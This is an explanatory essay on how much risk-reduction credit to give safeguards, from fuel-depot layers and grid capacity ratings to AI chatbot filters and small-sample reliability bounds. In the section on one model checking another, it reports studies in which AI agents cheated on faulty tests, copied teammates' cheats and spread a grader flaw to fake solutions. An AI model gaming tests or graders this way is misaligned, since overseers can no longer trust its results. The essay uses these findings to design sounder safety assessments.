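People who favour the all-or-nothing rule worry that companies will combine weak safeguards until the total looks strong. This happened at one of the fuel depots, where the study credited three layers: a manual shutdown that failed 40% of the time, an alarm that failed 30% of the time and an automatic valve that failed 42% of the time. None of these alone cuts the risk even fourfold, but multiplying their failure rates appears to show a twentyfold cut. The study then claimed another tenfold reduction for staff training and for the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures, which brought the total to 200-fold.

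Chambers and colleagues rejected the credit for training and for emergency procedures. They also found that the three layers shared too many components, and that the alarm relied on a gauge whose failure the study had already listed as a cause of overflows. If a shared cause tended to make the layers fail together, all three could fail in as many as 30% of overflows, and the twentyfold reduction would shrink to 3.3-fold. A tenfold minimum would have excluded all five items without a search for shared parts.

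Supporters of partial credit can answer that the problem at this depot was that the safeguards were not independent, rather than that they were weak. The reviewers called the alarm's 30% reasonable for an operator with nothing else to do, and the valve's 42% plausible. Partial credit was also common, since 11 of the 15 studies credited at least one layer with less than a tenfold reduction. Nine used a failure probability of 0.19, which assumes that the alarm fails one time in ten and that an operator who hears it fails to act one time in ten. Together, the alarm and operator would stop 81% of overflows, but a strict tenfold minimum would give them no credit.

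Zero credit also hides differences between plants, as it did for the chatbot with and without a filter. If two compressor buildings are identical except that only one has a fire system, the one without it will have 2.8 times as many uncontrolled fires, yet LOPA would assign both the same risk. The company might then spend money on the wrong building or buy equipment it does not need. Bridges and colleagues themselves say that industry has tended to overestimate risk and so to install unnecessary safety systems.

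*Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* proposes relaxing the limits. It reports that clients who tolerate a scenario with a single death once in 1,000 years, or with several deaths once in 10,000 years, use no modifiers. Clients with limits a hundred times stricter use modifiers heavily because they cannot meet the limits otherwise. A looser limit roughly allows for everything the calculation leaves out, but the allowance is the same for both compressor buildings, so it does not help the company tell them apart.

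Bridges and colleagues make a better argument from the uncertainty of the figures. If a failure probability could be wrong by a factor of ten, a safeguard credited with a risk reduction factor of 2.8 may not reduce risk at all. This argument is persuasive when the figure comes from a handbook, but less so when it comes from tests, because a weak safeguard fails often enough for tests to measure its failure rate. If a safeguard fails 35 of 100 realistic, independent tests, its risk reduction factor is probably between about 2.2 and 3.9, which is clearly above 1, the value that would mean no reduction.

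Maintenance is another reason to give partial credit. Bridges and colleagues want companies to identify all their protection layers so that they can maintain them as safety-critical equipment. A safeguard with no credit is not on that list, so a manager who needs to save money could let it decay without changing any number in the safety case. This argument about incentives is plausible but not backed by measurements. Credit alone also does not keep equipment in order. Bridges and colleagues call poor maintenance of credited layers a "huge problem", and *Are your credits worthy* asks whether safeguards will be available on demand at plants whose maintenance programmes have many deficiencies.

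Credit encourages maintenance only if poor maintenance reduces the credit. An all-or-nothing rule that gives tenfold credit to any safeguard with a risk reduction factor of at least 10 responds only when the factor crosses that threshold. A safeguard that drops from 15 to 11 keeps its full credit, while one that drops from 11 to 9 loses all of it, which gives its owner a strong reason to dispute the measurement. A derated safeguard loses a little credit with each extra hour of downtime, as long as someone keeps updating the derating factor.

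The all-or-nothing rule belongs to a simplified method, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. When layers share parts, Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to switch from LOPA to event trees or fault trees, which trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident. ISA also recommends a fuller analysis for fire and gas systems. It allows claims of risk reduction by a factor of 10 or less under a lighter standard, and applies the stricter rules for safety systems only to claims above 10. Engineers can therefore claim partial credit if they do the fuller analysis. For a derated safeguard, that means dropping the tenfold minimum but keeping the tests of specificity, independence and auditability. It also means not multiplying the credits for several weak safeguards together until someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

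## When does an average past record overstate the protection?

An average record overstates the protection when demands tend to arrive while the safeguard is down or working badly. Suppose a chatbot's filter is up 95% of the time, but half of all dangerous requests arrive during the other 5%. The filter can then stop at most half of them, so its risk reduction factor cannot exceed 2. Calculated from uptime alone, the limit would be 20.

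A safeguard's average past record overstates its protection whenever one cause both creates the need for the safeguard and disables it. For example, a popular post that teaches people to misuse a chatbot might bring enough traffic to crash its filter. Attackers may also wait for an outage. A safety case should therefore use the probability that the safeguard is working when it is needed.

To calculate the credit, the analyst divides demands by the conditions in which they arise:

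D = Σ pᵢdᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of demands that arise in condition i, dᵢ is the fraction of those demands that the safeguard stops, and Σ sums the products over all conditions. The figures below describe an invented filter that also works less well under heavy traffic.

| Condition | Share of hours | Share of demands | Fraction stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Heavy traffic | 15% | 30% | 60% |
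| Filter down | 5% | 30% | 0% |

Weighted by demands, D is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.54, which gives a risk reduction factor of 2.2. Averaged over the hours of the year, D would be 0.81 and the factor would be 5.3. The uneven timing of demands would not matter if the filter worked equally well in every condition.

An average past record can also understate the protection. Power companies schedule maintenance for periods of low demand, so a station may be ready more often at the winter peak than it is on average over the year.

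### Solar power after dark

The two weightings can give very different results, as they do for solar panels in Britain. Electricity shortages there mostly happen after dark, typically on winter evenings, when even a panel in perfect condition produces nothing. National Grid, which then ran the system, proposed derating factors of 1.17% to 1.76% for solar power, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Solar needs storage to compete in National Grid’s UK Capacity Market redesign* (2019). At those factors, a 100 MW solar farm would have counted as less than 2 MW.

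Most of that small credit was indirect, because solar power produced during the day lets batteries save their charge for the evening. National Grid said solar's derating factor would have been almost negligible without batteries.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Planners can predict that solar power will be absent at night, but in December 2022 a storm in the eastern United States disabled power stations they had expected to work. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, counted 1,702 generating units that broke down, lost output or failed to start (*Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott*, 2023). At the worst moment, these failures removed 90,500 MW, just as the cold was driving up demand. Grid operators in the southeast had to cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand, a record for the eastern grid.

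PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, came close to cutting off customers but avoided it. Its forced outages peaked at 46,124 MW at 7am on 24 December (Fitzpatrick, 2023, *Winter Storm Elliott Natural Gas Fuel Supply Issues*). Utility Dive reported that this was about 24% of PJM's capacity and that gas plants accounted for about 70% of the outages.

Independent failures could not plausibly produce such a figure. If PJM's roughly 1,400 units were of equal size and each was out 7% of the time, independently of the others, about 98 would be out in a typical hour, and the number would almost never exceed 140, or 10%. The cold made many units fail at once. FERC and NERC found that freezing and fuel problems accounted for 55% of the failures across the eastern grid. Mechanical and electrical faults also became more common as the temperature fell.

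According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), PJM's studies before the winter found enough generation even with extreme demand or a disrupted gas pipeline, and 99% of plant owners confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist. But PJM assumed in its capacity studies that the risk was greatest at peak demand, which usually comes in summer, so in terms of the formula, it gave too little weight to extreme cold.

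Plants' stated limits were also unreliable. Across the eastern grid, more than three quarters of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures within the units' documented operating limits. Idle plants did especially badly. Of the PJM units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% had a forced outage. A safeguard that is mostly on standby, such as an emergency shutdown for an AI system, could similarly have a clean record only because nobody has needed it.

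### Effective load carrying capability

Before the storm, PJM credited a gas, coal or nuclear plant with its maximum output multiplied by one minus its forced outage rate. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024) let PJM replace this average with effective load carrying capability, which measures how much a plant helps when the grid is short of power. PJM already used a version of it for wind, solar and batteries. The calculation, as Graf (2025), in *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*, and other PJM documents describe it, has five steps:

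1. Take the weather of 31 past years and shift each year by up to six days in either direction, so that a cold snap that fell on a holiday can also fall on a working day. This gives 403 yearly patterns of demand.
2. For each simulated day, pick a real day since June 2012 with a similar temperature, and apply the outages that power stations had on that day. A hundred draws for each pattern give 40,300 simulated years.
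3. Adjust demand until shortages occur on one day in ten years on average, the limit PJM plans for.
4. Add a little capacity of the type under study, and record how much the unmet demand falls.
5. Divide this by the fall that the same amount of perfectly reliable capacity would achieve.

If 100 MW of perfect capacity would cut unmet demand by 50 MWh a year and 100 MW of gas turbines would cut it by 31 MWh, the turbines' rating is 31/50, or 62%. One extra megawatt helps only during shortages, so an ordinary power station's rating is its average availability in those hours. This is the condition-weighted formula, where the weights come from a simulation.

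The second step matters most for linked failures. The model draws on what happened across the fleet on a real day, so stations that froze together in 2022 can freeze together in the simulation. But the weather data start in 1993 and the outage data only in 2012. The coldest day on Graf's list of extremes, in January 1994, reached −11°F, while the coldest listed day since 2012 reached −2°F. If the model takes its outages for the 1994 cold from milder days, it probably understates them.

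The table shows ratings before and after the change. *Power Market Update* (2025), a presentation on PJM's market, gives the old ratings for 2024/25. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* gives the first ratings under the new method, and its *Final ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Delivery Year* gives those now in force. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29* covers later years. Gas, coal and nuclear plants had no class rating before the change because PJM credited each plant on its own outage record.

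| Type | 2024/25 (old method) | 2025/26 | 2026/27 (now) | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed solar | 33% | 9% | 10% | 6% |
| Onshore wind | 21% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Four-hour battery | 92% | 59% | 54% | 57% |
| Gas combustion turbine | – | 62% | 63% | 59% |
| Gas combined cycle | – | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Coal | – | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Nuclear | – | 95% | 95% | 96% |

Solar lost most of its credit because most of the risk in the new model falls in winter, while onshore wind gained credit. Part of the change arose because the old method divided the combined contribution of wind, solar and storage among them, whereas the new one credits each type with what a little more of it would add. Gas turbines that can also burn a second fuel receive 76% credit for 2029/30, against 59% for those that cannot, which shows how much credit a plant can gain by removing one shared cause of failure.

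A rule change for demand response, in which customers agree to use less power when the grid is short, illustrates the formula. PJM had assumed that these customers would contribute nothing outside set hours. PJM (2025) reports that their rating rose from 69% to 92% when it removed this restriction. If nothing else had changed, 69/92, or 75%, of the risk would have fallen within those hours. The true share is less certain because PJM also revised its estimate of how these customers perform in winter.

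The rating of four-hour batteries rose at the same time, from 50% to 58%, although the batteries hadn't changed. With demand response available around the clock, they could hold their charge for longer. PJM expects their rating to fall from 57% in 2029/30 to 19% by 2042/43, in a calculation that changes only the mix of power stations and the pattern of demand. Similarly, however well a second chatbot filter performs alone, it adds protection only against the requests that the first filter misses.

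### Two safeguards facing the same demand

Downey, in *Transforming the power system for future generations*, compares one 400 MW power station with four of 100 MW. If each station is out 5% of the time, the chance of losing all 400 MW at once is 5% with the large station and 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, with the four small ones. The second figure assumes that the small stations fail independently, but four gas turbines on one pipeline would all stop if the pipeline froze.

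A correlation coefficient, written ρ, measures how far two safeguards depart from independence. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Suppose each fails with probability q. By definition, ρ is the chance that both fail, minus the q² expected from independence, divided by q(1 − q). Rearranging gives:

probability that both fail = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two safeguards each fail with probability q = 0.1 and their failures have correlation ρ = 0.3, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% for independent safeguards. At the same correlation, this ratio is larger for more reliable safeguards.

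| Correlation | Both fail, q = 0.1 | Risk reduction factor | Both fail, q = 0.01 | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 53 | 0.11% | 917 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 27 | 0.31% | 326 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1% | 100 |

A developer can avoid estimating ρ by collecting the demands that got past the first safeguard and measuring what share also get past the second. At q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, that share is 37%, although the second safeguard misses only 10% of all demands. The credit for the pair should be based on the 37% figure.

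Failures are often correlated because some demands are harder than others. For example, two filters might each miss 5% of ordinary dangerous requests and 55% of those in a rare language, which make up a tenth of all dangerous requests. Each filter misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of requests, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.25. If each filter instead had its 55% miss rate on a different tenth of the requests, both would miss only 0.75%, less than the 1% expected if their failures were independent overall. A second filter with different weaknesses can add more protection than a copy of the first, even if both filters catch 90% of dangerous requests in tests.

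### The beta factor

Plant engineers often use a simpler method for common-cause failure. They split a device's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of parts or a calibration error, that disables every similar device at once. The shared fraction is the beta factor, β. Two devices fail together either because the shared cause strikes or because each happens to fail on its own:

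probability that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

At q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability that both devices fail is 0.01 + 0.09² = 1.8%, compared with 1% if they were independent. A third identical device lowers it only to about 1.1%, and adding more cannot bring it below 1%, the probability of a shared-cause failure. The risk reduction factor therefore cannot exceed 1/(βq), which is 100 here, just as availability limited it for a single safeguard.

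For plant hardware, engineers commonly assume a β between 1% and 10%, often using a checklist that covers how well the devices are separated and how much their designs differ. These values don't obviously apply to language models. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions could share nearly all their failures, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

The method also assumes that a shared cause disables every component exposed to it. This is a fair approximation for two or three identical sensors, but it would have been a poor one for PJM in 2022, when the cold disabled only a quarter of the generating fleet. For two different safeguards with different failure rates, directly measuring how often they fail together is easier to defend than assuming a value for β.

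### When one model checks another

Using a different company's model as the checker may not avoid shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

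Pairs of models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using two accurate models together may therefore give less protection than their individual scores suggest.

The 60% cannot stand in for ρ, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not measure how often that happens. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts the worker's answer if the two match. If the checker is wrong on 20% of the questions that the worker gets wrong, and their answers match on 60% of the questions both get wrong, it accepts 12% of the worker's errors. If the same questions are hard for both and the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the worker gets wrong, it accepts 30%. For filters that can only block or allow, only how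 often they miss the same requests matters, because two filters that both miss a request have always made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A developer who uses one model to measure another's error rate will tend to underestimate it for the same reason. The remedy is to check each pair of models against answers known to be right, which for a filter means requests that people have labelled.

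These models answered the questions separately, but agents that work together can also pass failures on to each other. Vaid (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by giving AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see that a teammate's cheat had passed.

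Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread depended heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, while on another none of 3,055 agents cheated. It also depended on the model. The networks used a single OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in a smaller experiment, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

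In another of Vaid's experiments, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a failure probability of 0.6%. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 (34%) cheated too. If agents attempt to cheat on 34% of tasks instead of 7%, about five times as many cheats will get past a reviewer with the same failure rate. The reviewer's credit stays the same, but the safety case has to use the higher demand frequency.

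Agents can also share a way to get past the checker. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Knowledge of the flaw spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. An average taken just before the discovery would have made the grader look reliable, but every later solution exploited the flaw.

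A developer who wants credit for a checker should therefore test it with agents that share records and messages as they will in actual use. The developer can also use such a test to find out which changes help. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

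## What can be concluded from few failures, or none?

Suppose a developer sends 20 dangerous requests through a new filter, and the filter stops them all. The observed failure rate is zero, but a filter that misses one dangerous request in ten would still have a 12% chance of stopping all 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Because so few tests cannot distinguish a perfect filter from a mediocre one, the observed rate alone does not justify full credit. The safety case needs a failure rate estimate that accounts for the number of tests.

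### The upper bound after a clean record

One such figure is the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible. If a filter fails each demand with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of handling n demands without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a filter handles 20 demands without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9%. A filter with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of handling all 20 without one.

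*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for any level of confidence and uses it to plan small medical trials. The cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. For 95% confidence, they would need nine patients.

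For longer records, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a given complication.

| Clean demands | 95% upper bound | Shortcut 3/n | Risk reduction factor at the bound |
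|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 3.9 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 7.2 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 10 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 20 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A developer who wants to show the tenfold reduction that LOPA requires needs at least 29 tests with no failures. Inspectors use the same number to qualify methods of finding flaws in metal.

A single failure raises the requirement considerably. The record is now "at most one failure in n demands", and its probability has two terms:

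(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

At p = 10%, the smallest n that brings the left side down to 5% is 46.

| Failure rate to rule out | Demands needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developer has to choose the number of tests in advance, because each extension after a failure gives a poor filter another chance to pass. Suppose the plan is to stop after 29 tests if all are clean, but to carry on to 46 if there is one failure and pass the filter if there are no more. A filter that misses 10% of requests would then pass 7.2% of the time, instead of at most 5% with either number fixed in advance.

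### Starting from a belief

The 95% in the bound means that a filter with a failure rate above the bound would produce a record this good at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this filter's failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses what the assessor believed before the tests. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results.

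The beta distribution makes this easy. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a / (a + b). After r failures in n demands, the mean becomes:

(a + r) / (a + b + n)

The parameter a behaves like a number of failures seen before the tests began, and b like a number of successes. The British formula for interconnectors similarly counts the engineering model's estimate as one extra winter of data.

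The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when the prior should have little influence, sets both parameters to 0.5. After 20 demands without a failure, the mean failure rate is 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and there is a 95% chance the rate is below 9.0%.

Now suppose the assessor expects the filter to miss about 10% of dangerous requests, because similar filters do, and expresses this as a prior with a = 1 and b = 9. After the same 20 clean demands, the mean is 1/30, or 3.3%, and there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 9.8%. The classical method gives the same bound after 29 clean demands, so the prior is equivalent to nine extra clean demands.

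An assessor can hold a prior mean of 10% with more or less confidence. With a = 10 and b = 90, the mean is still 10%, but the prior counts as much as 100 demands instead of 10, so 20 tests without a failure lower the mean only to about 8.3%.

| Prior | Mean before testing | After 20 clean demands | After 200 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
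| Uniform (1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.50% | 0.050% |
| Weak belief in 10% (1, 9) | 10% | 3.3% | 0.48% | 0.050% |
| Firm belief in 10% (10, 90) | 10% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 0.48% |

After 20 demands without a failure, the estimated probability of failure on demand ranges from 2.4% to 8.3% depending on the prior, which corresponds to risk reduction factors from 42 down to 12. Anyone who wants a particular credit can probably find a respectable-looking prior that produces it, so a safety case has to include the source of the prior's numbers.

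Some of the disagreement between priors remains however many clean tests are run. The estimated failure probability is about twice as high under the uniform prior as under the Jeffreys prior after 20 clean demands, and still is after 2,000, because the uniform prior in effect adds one failure to the record and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. The ratio shrinks only as real failures occur. After ten failures, the totals are 11 and 10.5, and the choice between the two priors hardly matters.

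### Taking the worst prior

Few experts can state and defend a full prior distribution for a failure rate. Others may only be able to say that they are 99% confident the rate is below some figure. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the worst result.

The method grew out of a difficulty in licensing Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the difficulty. The reactor's designers originally required its shutdown software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and regulators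 accepted the weaker figure. At one stage, people seemed to argue that reasonable confidence in the stronger figure made it safe to treat the weaker one as true.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when that argument holds. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Before any tests, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts 99% of its weight on a failure rate of exactly 0.05% and the other 1% on certain failure. The chance that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.05%, nearly all of it from the 1% weight on certain failure. This is 21 times the 0.05% bound.

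One clean demand rules out certain failure, so the worst prior changes. It now puts the 1% on a rate high enough to do damage but low enough to have survived the tests. After 50 clean demands, that rate is about 2%. A system that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 50 tests, against 98% for one that fails 0.05% of the time, so the weight on the bad case falls from 1% to about 0.37%. The chance that the next demand fails becomes:

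0.9963 × 0.0005 + 0.0037 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00057

| Clean demands | Worst case with 90% confidence in 0.05% | Worst case with 99% confidence in 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

These figures look very good for so few tests. On their own, fifty demands without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 5.8%, about a hundred times the 0.057% in the table. The difference comes from the assessor's belief. The method prevents an assessor from adding unjustified detail to a belief, but it does not protect against an overconfident belief.

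The result also never falls below the 0.05% the assessor named, however long the clean record. Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by letting the assessor assign some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50%, 50 demands without a failure bring the worst case down to 0.032%. An expert might defend such a belief about a small program with a formal proof of correctness, but a chatbot filter that has already missed one request cannot be fault-free.

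Two later papers drop the assumption that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what an assessor can claim without it, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative method to tests whose results may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to records that contain failures and to claims about a run of future demands.

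Salako and Muhammad's comparison shows how much an assessor assumes by choosing a full prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46. They then kept only three facts about that prior: how much weight it puts on failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Without the prior's smooth shape, which nobody had evidence for, the number of failure-free demands needed rose by more than 42,000, to 46,861.

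When failures have been observed, the assessor needs to state beliefs about at least three ranges of the failure rate. With only two ranges, the worst prior can put all the favourable belief on a rate of exactly zero and the rest on near-certain failure. A single failure then rules out the zero rate, and no number of later successes can restore support for the claim. Filters for AI models do fail, so their assessors will need to state more than the single belief that is enough when no failures have been observed.

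### What testing alone cannot show

Each tenfold improvement in the bound takes ten times as many clean demands, and some safety targets are far out of reach. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in terms of running time. If an assessor starts with no useful prior belief and a program runs for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it runs for a further time t is:

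t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 failure-free hours there is an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must already have observed a billion. Aircraft makers work to targets of this size, usually less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure per ten billion hours on average. Testing a single copy of the system would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

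A strong prior can support a claim that the test evidence alone cannot, but then the claim rests on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million hours must have believed roughly that before testing. A developer's good record with earlier products adds little. If all ten earlier products met their targets and the assessor began with a uniform prior, the eleventh still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

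Repairing every fault the tests reveal does not avoid the limit either. Testers find the faults that cause failures most often first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units, a 3.6-fold improvement that took nearly twelve times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, which found it more cautious to count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. With the uniform prior, one failure then roughly doubles the number of demands needed, from 4,602 to 9,229.

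According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but also notes that very high reliability is very hard to show that way.

The bound depends on the number of demands, not on hours, so testing can support a stronger bound for systems that face few demands in use but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and testers could run ten a second, a test for the same one-in-a-billion target would take 16 days. This helped little with flight computers, which process inputs continuously. A filter against weapons instructions is closer to the favourable case, because truly dangerous requests may be rare but a developer can generate test requests by the thousand.

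The quality of the tests then becomes the main limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and how it recognises a failure more important. Even a small doubt of this kind can limit what a safety case can claim, however many tests are run. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test requests are so unlike real ones that the results mean nothing, and that in that case the filter would miss 10% of real requests. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% to the expected failure rate. A million clean tests would give a bound of 0.0003%, but the safety case could not honestly claim less than 0.1%.

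### Small tests of language models

Many specialised tests of language models contain only tens or hundreds of items, because experts have to write and check each one. The usual error bar is based on a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of items. When the model passes every item, p is zero and so is the error bar, so the published result shows no uncertainty.

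*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this method, which relies on the central limit theorem, on 80,000 simulated data sets with known success rates. Even with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, also performed poorly. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson score interval, which standard software includes.

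For 20 items with no failures, both recommended intervals have an upper end of 16.1%. The exact interval, the two-sided version of the bound derived above, has an upper end of 16.8%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious in general, but this difference of 0.7 percentage points is small compared with the gap between either figure and an error bar of zero.

One reason to keep the exact bound in a safety case is that the Wilson formula can be too generous when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. A safeguard that deserves credit should be near one end, whereas the main simulations drew success rates evenly from the whole range. After 20 demands with no failures, Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 11.9%, but a filter that fails 11.9% of the time has a 7.9% chance of handling 20 demands without failing, not 5%.

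Similarity between test items is a more serious problem than the choice of formula. Suppose a developer takes 30 attack templates and writes ten variants of each. If all 300 requests were independent, a test with no failures would give an upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate. If a filter that stops one variant always stops the other nine, the developer has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%. The correct bound usually lies between these two, but the developer can't work out where from a clean record, because only a pattern of failures would reveal how closely the variants are linked. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right width across test sizes. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same idea to planning, using earlier results to estimate how precise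 a new evaluation will be.

The tests must also reflect the conditions of use. Bishop and colleagues require each case to be as likely to appear in the test as in operation. A list of well-known attacks will not satisfy this if real attackers use new ones. Attackers also retry, so a bound on the failure rate per request does not apply to an attacker's whole series of attempts. If a filter misses 1% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 39% chance of getting at least one through.

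*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to allow for a mismatch between test conditions and use. In its example, a car component that recognises stop signs may miss at most 0.2% of them without giving a warning, and the developer must show this with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images of German stop signs, 0.2% would be 200 misses, but the component passes only if it misses fewer than 149. The car may also cross into France, where nobody has tested the component. Every image from outside the tested conditions counts as a failure. If such images make up 0.05% of those in use, the developer must show a failure rate of at most 0.15% on the test instead of 0.2%. In the derating formula, the untested images reduce coverage.

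Finally, test results include only the failures that someone notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader recognises only half of a filter's misses, 299 tests with no recorded failures bound the true failure rate at about 2%, rather than the 1% they would give if the grader caught every miss.

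### The mean or the bound

After 29 demands with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is 9.8%, while the posterior mean is 3.2% with a uniform prior and 1.7% with the Jeffreys prior. If a chatbot receives 100 dangerous requests a year, the safety case's estimate of how many will get through could therefore be about ten, three or two, depending on which figure is used.

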